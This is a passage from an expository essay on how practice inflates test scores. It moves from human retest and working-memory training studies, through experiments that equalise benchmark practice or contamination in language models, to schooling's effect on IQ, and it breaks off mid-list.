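Lievens and colleagues also reported that first-attempt scores predicted later performance, but retest scores did not. This loss of predictive power is much larger than uneven practice would normally cause. If a test predicts performance only through *g*, with a correlation of 0.40, the fall in loading from 0.80 to 0.72 would reduce the correlation to 0.36. To reduce it to 0.10, the standard deviation of people's gains would have to be nearly 4.

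A narrower range of ability among retakers probably also weakened the correlation. People who retake a selection test have often failed it once, so they may be more alike in ability than first-time candidates. This one sample is not enough to show that practice generally destroys a test's ability to predict.

In the earlier *Retest effects in operational selection settings*, Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005) followed candidates into their studies and found a less drastic problem. Those who repeated the ability test improved by half a standard deviation. Among people with the same score, those who had passed on the first attempt did better academically than those who had passed on the second. By Gulliksen's proposed standard for coaching, part of the repeaters' gain was therefore empty, because their academic work had not improved to match. Luck may also explain some of the difference. A repeater's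 earlier failure is evidence about their ability too, and an examiner who looks only at the second score ignores it.

The same study had a different result for a test of knowledge. Candidates who repeated it gained a third of a standard deviation, and their second score was the better predictor, probably because they had studied the subject between attempts and what they learned was useful later.

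### What a practised score is still good for

Scores obtained after practice can still rank people who have had similar practice. In the study by Robison and colleagues, estimates of the students' fluid intelligence from the first and second attempts correlated at 0.89, so those who did well the first time mostly did well again. An employer choosing among candidates who have all taken the test twice loses little by using the second score, unless the candidates' other preparation differed greatly.

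Comparing practised with unpractised people is riskier, especially near a pass mark. Suppose an employer accepts anyone who scores at least 0.9. A candidate who scores 0.7 fails, but an average retest gain of 0.26 would raise that score to 0.96, which is a pass. An equally able candidate who applies only once is rejected. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who could retake identical tests, and found that scores rose on the second and third attempts.

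An employer who knows how often each candidate has taken the test can adjust for the average gain, but not for each person's own gain. Giving everyone practice beforehand is fairer. Sommer and Arendasy report that explaining how a test works reduces anxiety but hardly changes scores. Working through sample questions raises scores by 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations, and coaching raises them by 0.33 to 0.64. Free sample questions therefore most help candidates who could not otherwise get them, and they bring the group closer to equal practice.

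The score also measures the practised skill well. If a job involves reading the same kind of diagram every day, an employer may want to know how well a candidate reads those diagrams after practice, and has little reason to care whether the skill came from *g* or from practice.

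## Experiments that train one skill and test others

Retesting alone often cannot separate general ability from skill at the test, so researchers also train people on one task and test them on others they have not practised.

### A student who learned to repeat 79 digits

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student, S.F., who practised repeating digits. A researcher read out random digits at one per second, and S.F. repeated them in order. If he got them all right, the next sequence was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. At first he could repeat 7 digits, like most adults, and after more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79.

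S.F., a runner, turned groups of three or four digits into running times. For example, 3526 could become 35 minutes 26 seconds, a plausible time for ten kilometres. Someone who can remember seven items could remember up to 28 digits this way. To go further, S.F. had to keep the running times in order. In *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, Chase and Ericsson describe how he arranged his groups in a hierarchy, which he refined as he practised. After 18 months he had reached 70 digits, and his progress showed no sign of levelling off.

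He did as well as lifelong memory experts on other memory tests that used digits, but his span for letters was only about six. His method depended on knowing many running times, and he had no similar knowledge to give a string of consonants meaning. Practice had given him a very good way to store digits but had not enlarged his short-term memory.

This result shows that a score can rise more than tenfold without any general improvement in memory. It comes from only one person, so it is not evidence of how many people could learn such a method.

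Practice at a related skill can also raise digit span. Chase and Ericsson note that experts in mental calculation usually have digit spans two or three times the normal length, as a side effect of their work with numbers.

### Working-memory training

Psychologists have since looked for exercises that strengthen memory itself. Working memory and fluid intelligence share about half their variance, so increasing working memory capacity might also improve reasoning.

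*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported the improvement described in its title. Volunteers practised the dual *n*-back task. At each step, a square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. The person has to decide whether the position, the letter or both match those from *n* steps earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are K, R, K, the third letter matches the first. The program increases *n* when the person does well, so the task remains difficult.

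Four groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, about 25 minutes a day, and each had an untrained control group. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that the trained volunteers did better than the control groups on a second test of fluid intelligence, and that training accounted for 7% of the variance in scores. Jaeggi and colleagues also found larger gains after more training. They concluded that people can improve their fluid intelligence without practising intelligence tests.

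### Small groups and shortened tests

The test and time limit varied across the four groups, which makes the effect of extra training hard to interpret. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) list the differences in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*. The 8-day group answered 18 questions from Raven's matrices. The other groups took a 29-question matrix test called the BOMAT. The 12-day and 17-day groups had 10 minutes for it, and the 19-day group had 20. Taken separately, neither the 8-day group nor the 12-day group gained significantly more than its control group.

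Some of the groups had only seven or eight people. In a simple comparison of two groups of eight, training would have to raise scores by about 1.5 standard deviations, or more than 20 IQ points, for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With groups this small, researchers miss most real effects and usually overestimate the ones they find.

In *Can intelligence be increased by training on a task of working memory?*, Moody (2009) objected to the time limit on the BOMAT. People normally have 45 minutes for the test, and its questions get harder as it goes on. Most of the volunteers answered fewer than 14 of the 29 questions, so they hardly reached the ones that require the most reasoning. Each puzzle also has 15 cells, compared with 9 in Raven's matrices, and half of the training task was remembering where a square had appeared. Training could have helped people keep track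 of the cells without making them better at finding the pattern.

Jaeggi and colleagues defended the time limit by citing a correlation of 0.95 between timed and untimed scores. Moody traced this figure to a footnote in an earlier paper, which described unpublished work from some forty years before. That work used Raven's matrices and cut the time by at most half. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only that the two versions rank people in nearly the same order. Training could still raise the timed score without changing the untimed score.

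Jaeggi and colleagues dealt with some of these problems in a larger 2010 study in which everyone took both tests. According to Redick and colleagues, people who trained on the dual n-back gained 0.98 standard deviations on Raven's matrices, and the control group gained 0.10. On the BOMAT they gained 0.49 and the control group gained 0.29, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result for Raven's matrices is impressive, but a rise in fluid intelligence should have produced a clear gain on both tests.

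### Active control groups

In both studies, the main comparison was with people who did nothing between the two tests. This controls for the retest effect, because everyone takes the test twice. But people who have trained for weeks may also expect to do better and so try harder. *Up, down, and all around?* lists alertness, motivation and the experience of being rewarded among the other things that can differ between the groups.

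Suppose everyone gains 0.25 standard deviations from taking the test again, and the trained group gains another 0.15 from trying harder. The comparison will show a training effect of 0.15 even if the training didn't improve reasoning. An active control group avoids this problem by spending the same amount of time on a different but equally demanding task.

Redick and colleagues gave one group 20 sessions of dual n-back and a second group 20 sessions of visual search, in which people look for a target among other shapes. A third group did no training. Earlier studies with more than 500 people had found that working-memory capacity made no difference to performance on this kind of search task, so practising it was unlikely to increase that capacity. All three groups took 17 tests of fluid intelligence, knowledge, working memory, multitasking and speed.

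Both trained groups improved at their own task, but the dual n-back group did no better than the visual search group or the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. The untrained group is a useful comparison because, if visual search training had improved people's reasoning, comparing only the two trained groups would have hidden a similar benefit from dual n-back training.

*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (Thompson, Waskom and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar result. One group trained working memory, while an active control group practised tracking objects, an attention task. Both groups kept their new skill for at least six months, but neither improved on other tests, including other tests of working memory.

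### Averages across many trials

*Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Training improved scores on other working-memory tests, but compared with active control groups, it produced no convincing gains in reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic.

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined the results of several meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. Their data covered 21,968 people and included training with video games, music, chess and games that involve exercise. The table gives the average gain over the control groups, in standard deviations. The figures in the last column are also corrected for publication bias, which arises because researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

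| Training and tests | All control groups | Active control groups | Active control groups, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, memory tests | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, other tests | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All types of training, tests unlike the training | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Most of the apparent far transfer disappears when trained groups are compared with active control groups. Correcting for publication bias makes less difference. The correction involves some judgement, and when no corrected estimate was clearly above zero, Sala and colleagues generally chose the one closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. But even without any correction, a standard meta-analysis of the working-memory studies with active control groups gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.07, where the upper end is equivalent to about one IQ point.

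Near transfer remained after all of these checks and was largest in typically developing children. But higher scores on memory tests do not necessarily reflect a larger working memory. The tests share features with the training tasks, and people may have learned ways to handle those features, much as S.F. did with digits. Sala and colleagues favour this explanation because a larger working memory should also have raised scores on other tests.

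### A two-year trial

Most training programmes last only a few weeks, which may be too short to change general ability. *Working memory training won’t make you more intelligent* (Young, 2022) describes a much longer trial by Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm, with 225 German schoolchildren who were about 14 years old at the start. Roughly half of them trained for an hour every two weeks, for a total of 40 hours over two years, on three kinds of working-memory task using letters, numbers and positions.

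The trained children became much better than the control group at all three tasks. The researchers also found signs of a more general improvement in working memory, but the training did not raise the children's intelligence scores.

Weak control groups usually make training look more effective than it is, so they can't easily explain a result like this. The small number of children is a more serious limitation. A simple comparison of two groups this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.37 standard deviations, or 5 to 6 IQ points. Using the children's earlier scores makes the comparison more sensitive, but it could still miss a gain of one or two points. Defenders of training could also argue that an hour every two weeks is too little, however long it continues.

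### The small gain from n-back training

The best statistical case for training comes from Au and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis of n-back studies. They found an average gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3 to 4 IQ points.

The Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence* describes three objections from critics. They said Au and colleagues had left out some relevant studies, had not adjusted for differences between the groups before training, and had not separated the two types of control group carefully enough. Ignoring the initial differences can make training look helpful even when the trained group gained less than the control group. In one of the studies, only the control group improved, but the study counted as a success for training because the trained group, which had started with higher scores, still finished with higher ones.

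Au and colleagues' own results showed a gain of 0.28 compared with untreated control groups and 0.08 compared with active ones. They had some reason not to emphasize the difference, since it was not statistically significant and there were only 12 comparisons of each kind. But later results followed the same pattern. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that the 2016 meta-analysis found a gain from n-back training of 0.26 with untreated control groups and 0.15 with active ones.

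The effect of 0.15 was statistically significant, but some of the studies it was based on were poor. The five with the largest effects had fewer than 20 people per group and used a single test of reasoning. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's scores rose. A control group has no obvious reason to become worse at reasoning, so these differences were probably due to chance or to a loss of motivation. A real gain of one or two IQ points is still possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

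N-back training makes people much better at the n-back. The Psychonomic Society's *Working memory workout* describes a meta-analysis by Soveri and colleagues in which people made very large gains on n-back tasks they had not practised. According to Sala and colleagues, the same meta-analysis found no far transfer in healthy adults.

### People who improve most during training

Another defence is that averages hide a real benefit for some people. If training improves reasoning by enlarging working memory, it should help only people whose working memory has grown, so far transfer should occur only in people who also show near transfer.

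Jaeggi and colleagues found some support for this idea in a later study of schoolchildren. The trained children as a whole gained no more on reasoning tests than a control group that had practised a knowledge-based task. The researchers then split the trained children in half by how much they had improved at the training task. The half that had improved more gained more on the reasoning tests than the control group did.

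Comparing the children who improved most during training with the whole control group can make the training seem to improve reasoning when it doesn't, because those children may differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose the training has no effect on reasoning, but half of the children in each group are keen and gain 0.4 standard deviations on any test they repeat, while the other half gain nothing. Both groups gain 0.2 on average. If the keen children also improve most during training, that half of the trained group will gain 0.4, twice as much as the control group. It would be fairer to compare them with the control children who improved most at their own task.

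*Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* describes another trial in which researchers split trained children in the same way. They found no significant transfer in either half, but the two trials are hard to compare because the training differed in length and appeal.

Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found no relationship between the size of a study's gains in working memory and its gains on other tests. They compared study averages, so a link could still exist among individuals. The German trial is a stronger test because its trained children improved broadly in working memory, which should have produced far transfer, but showed no gain in intelligence.

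### Differences between training programmes

In 2019, a group of 48 researchers argued that different types of training should be expected to have different effects. On this view, some programmes could work even if the average effect is zero. Gobet and Sala reply in *Cognitive training* that chance alone can make studies appear to disagree.

In one example, a computer generated the results of 30 studies of whether people who are satisfied with their jobs are also committed to their employers. All of the results came from a single true correlation of 0.33, with an average of 40 people per study, yet the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. They were significant in 83% of the studies of large organisations but in only half of the studies of small ones. A reader might reasonably conclude that the size of the organisation matters, even though the true correlation was the same for large and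 small organisations.

In the second-order meta-analysis, chance could account for all the differences in far transfer between types of training. But across the 70 samples in working-memory studies with active control groups, the gains varied less than chance alone would normally produce. The researchers therefore probably overestimated chance variation, and this could hide small real differences. Some of the averages also rest on very few studies. For example, only three chess studies had an active control group.

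Trials published since 2025 have had mixed results:

- In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, six training sessions improved exact calculation but not estimation. The 89 children were about nine years old, and each of the three groups had about 30.
- The children in *Executive Function and Transfer Effect Training in Children*, a small pilot study, gained nothing in fluid intelligence.
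- Older adults in *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* became better than an active control group at remembering to do things later, such as taking medication after breakfast. Training on several mental skills helped with more kinds of reminder than training on working memory alone.

The two positive results could have occurred without a rise in general ability, because both tasks use skills similar to the trained ones. Exact calculation involves holding intermediate results in mind, and remembering to do something later involves keeping an intention in mind. The researchers who ran the calculation trial similarly conclude that transfer depends on how much the trained processes overlap with those the new task requires.

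### How much a lack of transfer can rule out

When people improve at a trained task but not at others, the simplest explanation is that they have learned a narrow skill. An employer should not expect someone who has become very good at the dual n-back to learn a new job any faster.

The trials are less informative about what general ability consists of. In the earlier example of mutualism, a gain in one ability raised each of the others by about a sixth as much. Compared with active control groups, the average gain on memory tests was 0.24. The mutualism example would therefore predict a gain of 0.04 on other tests, almost exactly what Sala and colleagues found. The example of Thomson's bonds would predict 0.14, well above the upper end of the confidence interval. But the bonds model could still be right if people had mostly learned tricks for memory tests.

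The evidence is too narrow to support Sala and colleagues' conclusion that the lack of far transfer is a constant of human cognition. It covers particular kinds of training, most of them short. The 20 sessions in a typical dual n-back trial total about ten hours, and even the 40 hours in the German trial amount to less than two weeks of school. Education, which Young reports is the one intervention consistently found to raise intelligence, involves several hours of varied work a day for many years.

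## Experiments that equalise what language models have practised

In a human training trial, researchers control only the practice they provide. They can't remove what people learned beforehand, and they can't test the same person both with and without the training. With a language model, they can fine-tune one copy and leave another unchanged. Apart from some randomness in training, any difference between the copies' scores comes from the added practice.

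Comparing models from different developers is harder because most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't see how much each model has trained on the test task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed giving every model the same large amount of practice for the test before comparing scores. They compared this to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it.

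### The lead of newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which are pretrained but not separately fine-tuned. The models dated from 2021 to mid-2024 and had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, the grade-school word problems.

Models with more pretraining usually score higher, so the comparison has to allow for computing power. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining is

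C = 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a fragment of text. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B is almost nine times smaller but trained on 15 trillion, which gives 7.2 × 10²³. By this measure they had similar amounts of training, and their scores were also close.

The researchers then fitted this equation to all the models:

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + error

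- A is a model's accuracy, and r is the accuracy it would get by guessing.
- c is the amount of compute (on the log scale) at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute.

The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers divided the models at late 2023 because developers then began reporting practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Moving the date to September 2023 or January 2024 made little difference.

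### The same practice for every model

Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks as practice for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples as practice for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared. The remaining difference of about half a point on each benchmark was not statistically significant.

Older models gained far more from the practice than newer ones, as would be expected if the newer ones had already had plenty of it. Before fine-tuning, models in the Pythia family did no better than guessing, while the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly superior. After fine-tuning, the relationship between compute and scores was almost the same for both families. Pythia's original scores mainly reflected that it had not yet learned to do this kind of test.

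Models with more compute still did better after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not also erased real differences by pushing every model towards the same score. The equation accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94% before fine-tuning.

The method assumes that practice eventually stops helping. Suppose practice can add at most 20 points to a score, and a newer model has already gained 19. Enough extra practice will give an older model all 20 and the newer model one more, which removes the newer model's head start. If practice kept adding points indefinitely, the newer model would stay ahead, and an examiner could mistake its lead for ability.

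The researchers could also have missed a small real improvement. In a separate analysis, they estimated how much of the newer models' lead was not due to practice. For GSM8K the estimate was zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real gain of up to about 6 points. The MMLU estimate is more precise and is compatible with a gain of only a point or two.

### Recreating the lead in older models

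If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce a similar one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the larger pre-November 2023 models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Giving both groups further practice cut these leads to 0.6 points.

This shows that practice can produce a lead the size of the newer models', but not that practice produced theirs. As a further check, the researchers trained a program to tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and accuracy. With GSM8K scores, it was right 74% of the time, but when they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies, it was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

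### The same questions in another format

Contamination might also explain why newer models did better, since MMLU and GSM8K had been public for years. To examine this, the researchers also used ARC Challenge, which has school-level questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Evaluators usually score these two benchmarks without showing the model the possible answers. They calculate how likely the model is to continue the question with each answer and count the most likely one as its choice. But in MMLU, the model sees four lettered options and has to pick one.

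The researchers scored all three benchmarks both ways. The table gives the difference in percentage points between newer and older models at equal compute.

| Benchmark | Options hidden | Options listed | Options listed, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Newer models had a significant lead only when the options were listed and the older models had not had the same practice. A model that had memorised the facts in the answers should have done better whether or not the options were listed. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more. These results are averages, so some models may still have memorised questions.

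In this experiment, the practice questions for MMLU also removed the lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Skill at the format carried over from one benchmark to another, which is near transfer.

### Benchmarks where some of the lead remained

Equal practice removed less of the newer models' lead on some harder benchmarks. The lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems, though it disappeared on GPQA, a science test.

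MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, equal practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. So some of the lead that remained on the original ten-option questions was due to practice that didn't match the test closely. The rest could be a real improvement, but this experiment can't separate that from the effect of mismatched practice.

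### Fine-tuning before every test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method much more widely. They fine-tuned 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on different benchmarks.

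They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that are in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share that are in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks gave the same order for 76% of pairs on average before fine-tuning and 88% after. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

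The first principal component also grew, from 70% of the variance to 86%. Unequal preparation by developers could produce a general factor in AI scores, but if it were the main cause here, equal practice should have weakened the factor. The factor may still not be an ability to learn. Scores on it rise with pretraining compute, and the largest model in the sample had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Fine-tuning equalises preparation for a test but doesn't remove differences in pretraining compute or model size.

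Zhang and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had created the agreement. They measured how well each model, before fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For base models, the ranking on this task agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (tau = 0.78), so the order was largely there beforehand. The agreement was much weaker for instruction-tuned models (tau = 0.51).

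The researchers left out six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. This makes the method look a little better than it may be in general use.

Giving every model the same improper advantage can largely preserve their ranking. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) studies the effect of choosing a model's training settings by its test scores. 18 of 40 models changed rank when one model was tuned this way and the model it was compared with was not, but only 2 changed rank when every model was.

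### Small models that memorised the test

Contamination has a very different effect from practice on similar questions. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained small models of at most 220 million parameters on the public test questions and answers of HELM-lite, a collection of ten benchmarks. They trained each model on nine of the benchmarks and tested it on all ten.

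One model with 69 million parameters scored 88.5% on MMLU and 98.0% on GSM8K, above the public leaderboard's best scores in May 2025 of 80.9% and 95.6%. On OpenBookQA, the benchmark left out of its training, it scored 0%, while the leaderboard's best model scored 97.2%. Another small model averaged 87.9% on the benchmarks it had trained on and 5.3% on those it had not.

In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) point out that a studious scholar and an answer key can both get 100% on an exam. These small models were close to being answer keys. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, they did worse than guessing, so they had apparently not even learned to answer in the right form.

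The experiment shows that a leaderboard score can be worthless as evidence of ability, but Hasan and colleagues deliberately created the worst case. A large model that has seen a few test questions among trillions of tokens would not score so much lower on a new benchmark. Its score on the original benchmark might be only slightly too high, which is harder to detect.

### Reasoning models

All these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced. The 56 base models date from before July 2024, the 61 in the follow-up date from before 2025, and the HELM-lite leaders included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The results therefore do not show how much of the progress since then is due to training on the test task.

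More recent work studies reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and usually learn to do so through reinforcement learning or from worked solutions. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned copies of one small model, each on 1,000 examples from one of four datasets. Accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points between the copies. Scores equalised through ordinary fine-tuning can therefore depend heavily on the choice of practice material.

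Wang and Heckel's alternative lets a model practise on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each of the other questions 32 times, and the training program rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer. To check whether the models were only fitting the questions they practised on, Wang and Heckel let them practise on half of the MATH problems and found that accuracy was nearly the same on the other half.

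They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. In the published results, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models were given equal practice, this average lead almost disappeared. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill version kept an advantage, perhaps because it was trained on the answers of a much stronger model.

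The size of the change is uncertain because the scores before practice came from other papers, which may have used different test conditions. In a comparison using Llama models, the base model's score on the MATH problems rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, but the further-trained version's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, which practice should not normally cause. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could lower the score of a model that has learned to reason at length.

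A separate experiment supports their main point without giving the model any extra practice. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B start every answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

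Beginning an answer with "Okay" adds no mathematics, so the base model could already solve these problems. In a late stage of Olmo's training, 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning began with the word. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated a shortened version of the stage, the accuracy of answers beginning with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, so training data can turn an arbitrary word into a cue. "Okay" still improved accuracy after the replacement, perhaps because it had already done so before that stage. Reinforcement learning had much the same effect as supplying the cue, because it made the model more likely to begin in a way that led to careful working.

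Reinforcement learning can do more than this. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that controlled every stage of training. The researchers counted a gain as real if the model could solve a larger number of problems at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning produced such gains when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but within the model's reach. The results for Qwen and Olmo may therefore not apply to models trained for much longer on harder problems.

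### What an equalised score measures

An equalised score measures how well a model does after a particular course of training, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. The two test-takers from the first example show why this can be closer to general ability than an ordinary score. Person A had high general ability and no practice, person B had average ability and a lot of practice, and both scored 1.2. If A does the same practice and reaches the same level of specific skill, A's score becomes

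0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4

B gains nothing from further practice and stays at 1.2. The whole difference now comes from *g*.

This works only if practice brings every test-taker to the same level of specific skill. Practice also removes the novelty that Gignac and Szodorai require in a test of intelligence, since every test-taker has now seen thousands of similar questions. The score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a task it had not been prepared for.

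One objection to equalising is that skill gained in training is real skill. Skill with the multiple-choice format is of little use outside exams, but a model that has practised mathematics problems may solve more of them for its users, however it learned to. Someone who wants to use a model as it is should therefore look at its ordinary score, preferably on the work it will do. Saxon and colleagues similarly argue for testing specific capabilities that matter to users. Equalised scores are more useful to someone choosing a model to train further.

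The objection is weaker when people treat a high mathematics score as a sign of wider ability. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that a short course of fine-tuning on reasoning examples substantially improved mathematics scores, but scores in coding, science and general knowledge improved little or not at all, and sometimes fell. With longer training, scores on most benchmarks dipped and then recovered, so a test partway through can make the side effects look worse than they end up being.

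A single equalised score also hides how quickly a model learned. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of training a model with 30 billion parameters, proposes measuring "learning aptitude" by testing a model repeatedly during fine-tuning and fitting a line:

score = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

Suppose two models have had the same amount of practice when they are first tested. One scores 50 and gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in practice, while the other scores 40 and gains 12. After ten times the initial practice, the first leads by 55 to 52. After a hundred times, the second leads by 64 to 60. An examiner who gives both models equal practice can therefore get either ranking, depending on the amount.

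This measure is the closest in these studies to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, but it does not account for what a model knew at the start. A model may improve quickly because it learns well, or because a little practice brings out what it already learned about the subject in pretraining, as the word "Okay" did for Olmo.

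## Schooling and rising scores across generations

School lasts for years and covers many subjects, so it is far more likely than laboratory training to change general ability. People who stay at school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but this is partly because pupils with high scores tend to stay longer. To estimate the effect of schooling, researchers look for pupils who got more of it for reasons unrelated to their ability.

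### The Norwegian school reform

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Municipalities made the change in different years, so boys of the same age could face different requirements depending on where they lived. At about 19, men took an ability test for the military. Brinch and Galloway (2012), in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, analysed the scores of 107,223 men born from 1950 to 1958. They compared the change in average scores in municipalities that had just adopted the reform with the change over the same period in those that had not.

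The reform raised average IQ by 0.60 points and average schooling by 0.163 years. The increase in schooling was small because the average boy already had more than ten years of it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the effect of a full year:

0.603 / 0.163 = 3.7 IQ points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 5.5. A simple comparison of men with more and less schooling gave a higher figure, 5.1 points per year, as expected, because abler boys tend to stay in school longer. Brinch and Galloway also repeated their analysis as if the reform had come two years earlier or later. They found no significant effect in either case, so existing local trends probably do not explain the gain.

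The division is valid only if the reform raised scores solely by making school longer. But the reform also introduced a standard academic curriculum, which could have helped boys who would have stayed on anyway. If better teaching accounted for 0.3 of the 0.6 points, the effect of an extra year would be only 1.8 points. Brinch and Galloway acknowledge this problem, which does not affect their estimate for the reform as a whole.

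### The range of estimates

*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets, including the Norwegian results, from three kinds of study, covering more than 600,000 people in total.

| Comparison | IQ points per year of schooling | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same early test score but different amounts of later education | 1.2 | 1.1 |
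| People who were at school before and after a change in the law | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The cut-off studies work because two children born days apart can be a whole school year apart. Researchers use the age trend within each year group to subtract the effect of being slightly older. The children in these studies were about ten on average and still at school, whereas the other two kinds of study mostly tested adults. Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* that part of the benefit fades soon after people leave school. The rest seems to last, since the gain from changes in the law was no smaller at 71 than at 18.

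The lowest estimate, 1.2 points, may still be too high, because a single early test measures ability imperfectly. Suppose two teenagers both score 110. One will leave school and the other will go to university, and those groups average 100 and 115 respectively. If 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences, the best estimates of their abilities are 108 and 111. The future student is already 3 points ahead, and after three years of university this would look like a gain of a point a year. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect of higher education on intelligence in longitudinal data* makes this criticism and finds a smaller effect of higher education after allowing for measurement error.

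Estimates from single studies vary even more, from 1 to 10.8 points per year according to *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* used a different method, based on genetic variants associated with longer education, and estimated 2.4 points. That estimate could be wrong if the variants also affect test scores other than through education.

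Schooling almost certainly raises scores, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The gains are much broader than those from laboratory training. In the cut-off studies, scores rose by 6.2 points per year on tests of material taught at school, such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 on other tests. Changes in the law raised scores on fluid tests, which included reasoning, memory and speed, by 2.3 points per year. These broad gains could come from a rise in *g* or from improvements in many separate skills. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell which, because most of the studies had analysed each test separately.

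### Three models of what schooling raises

Ritchie and colleagues addressed this question in their 2015 study of 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area. Most of them had taken an intelligence test at school in 1947, when they were 11. At about age 70, they took ten tests, including the original one, and reported how many years of full-time education they had completed. Their schooling had hardly differed before age 11, so the early score could measure their ability before some got more education than others.

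The researchers compared three models. In each, the score at 11 predicts both years of education and *g* at 70.

- **Model A:** Education affects only *g*, so it raises each test score in proportion to the test's g-loading.
- **Model B:** Education affects *g* and also has direct effects on two tests. One involves recalling a short story, and the other involves matching symbols to digits at speed.
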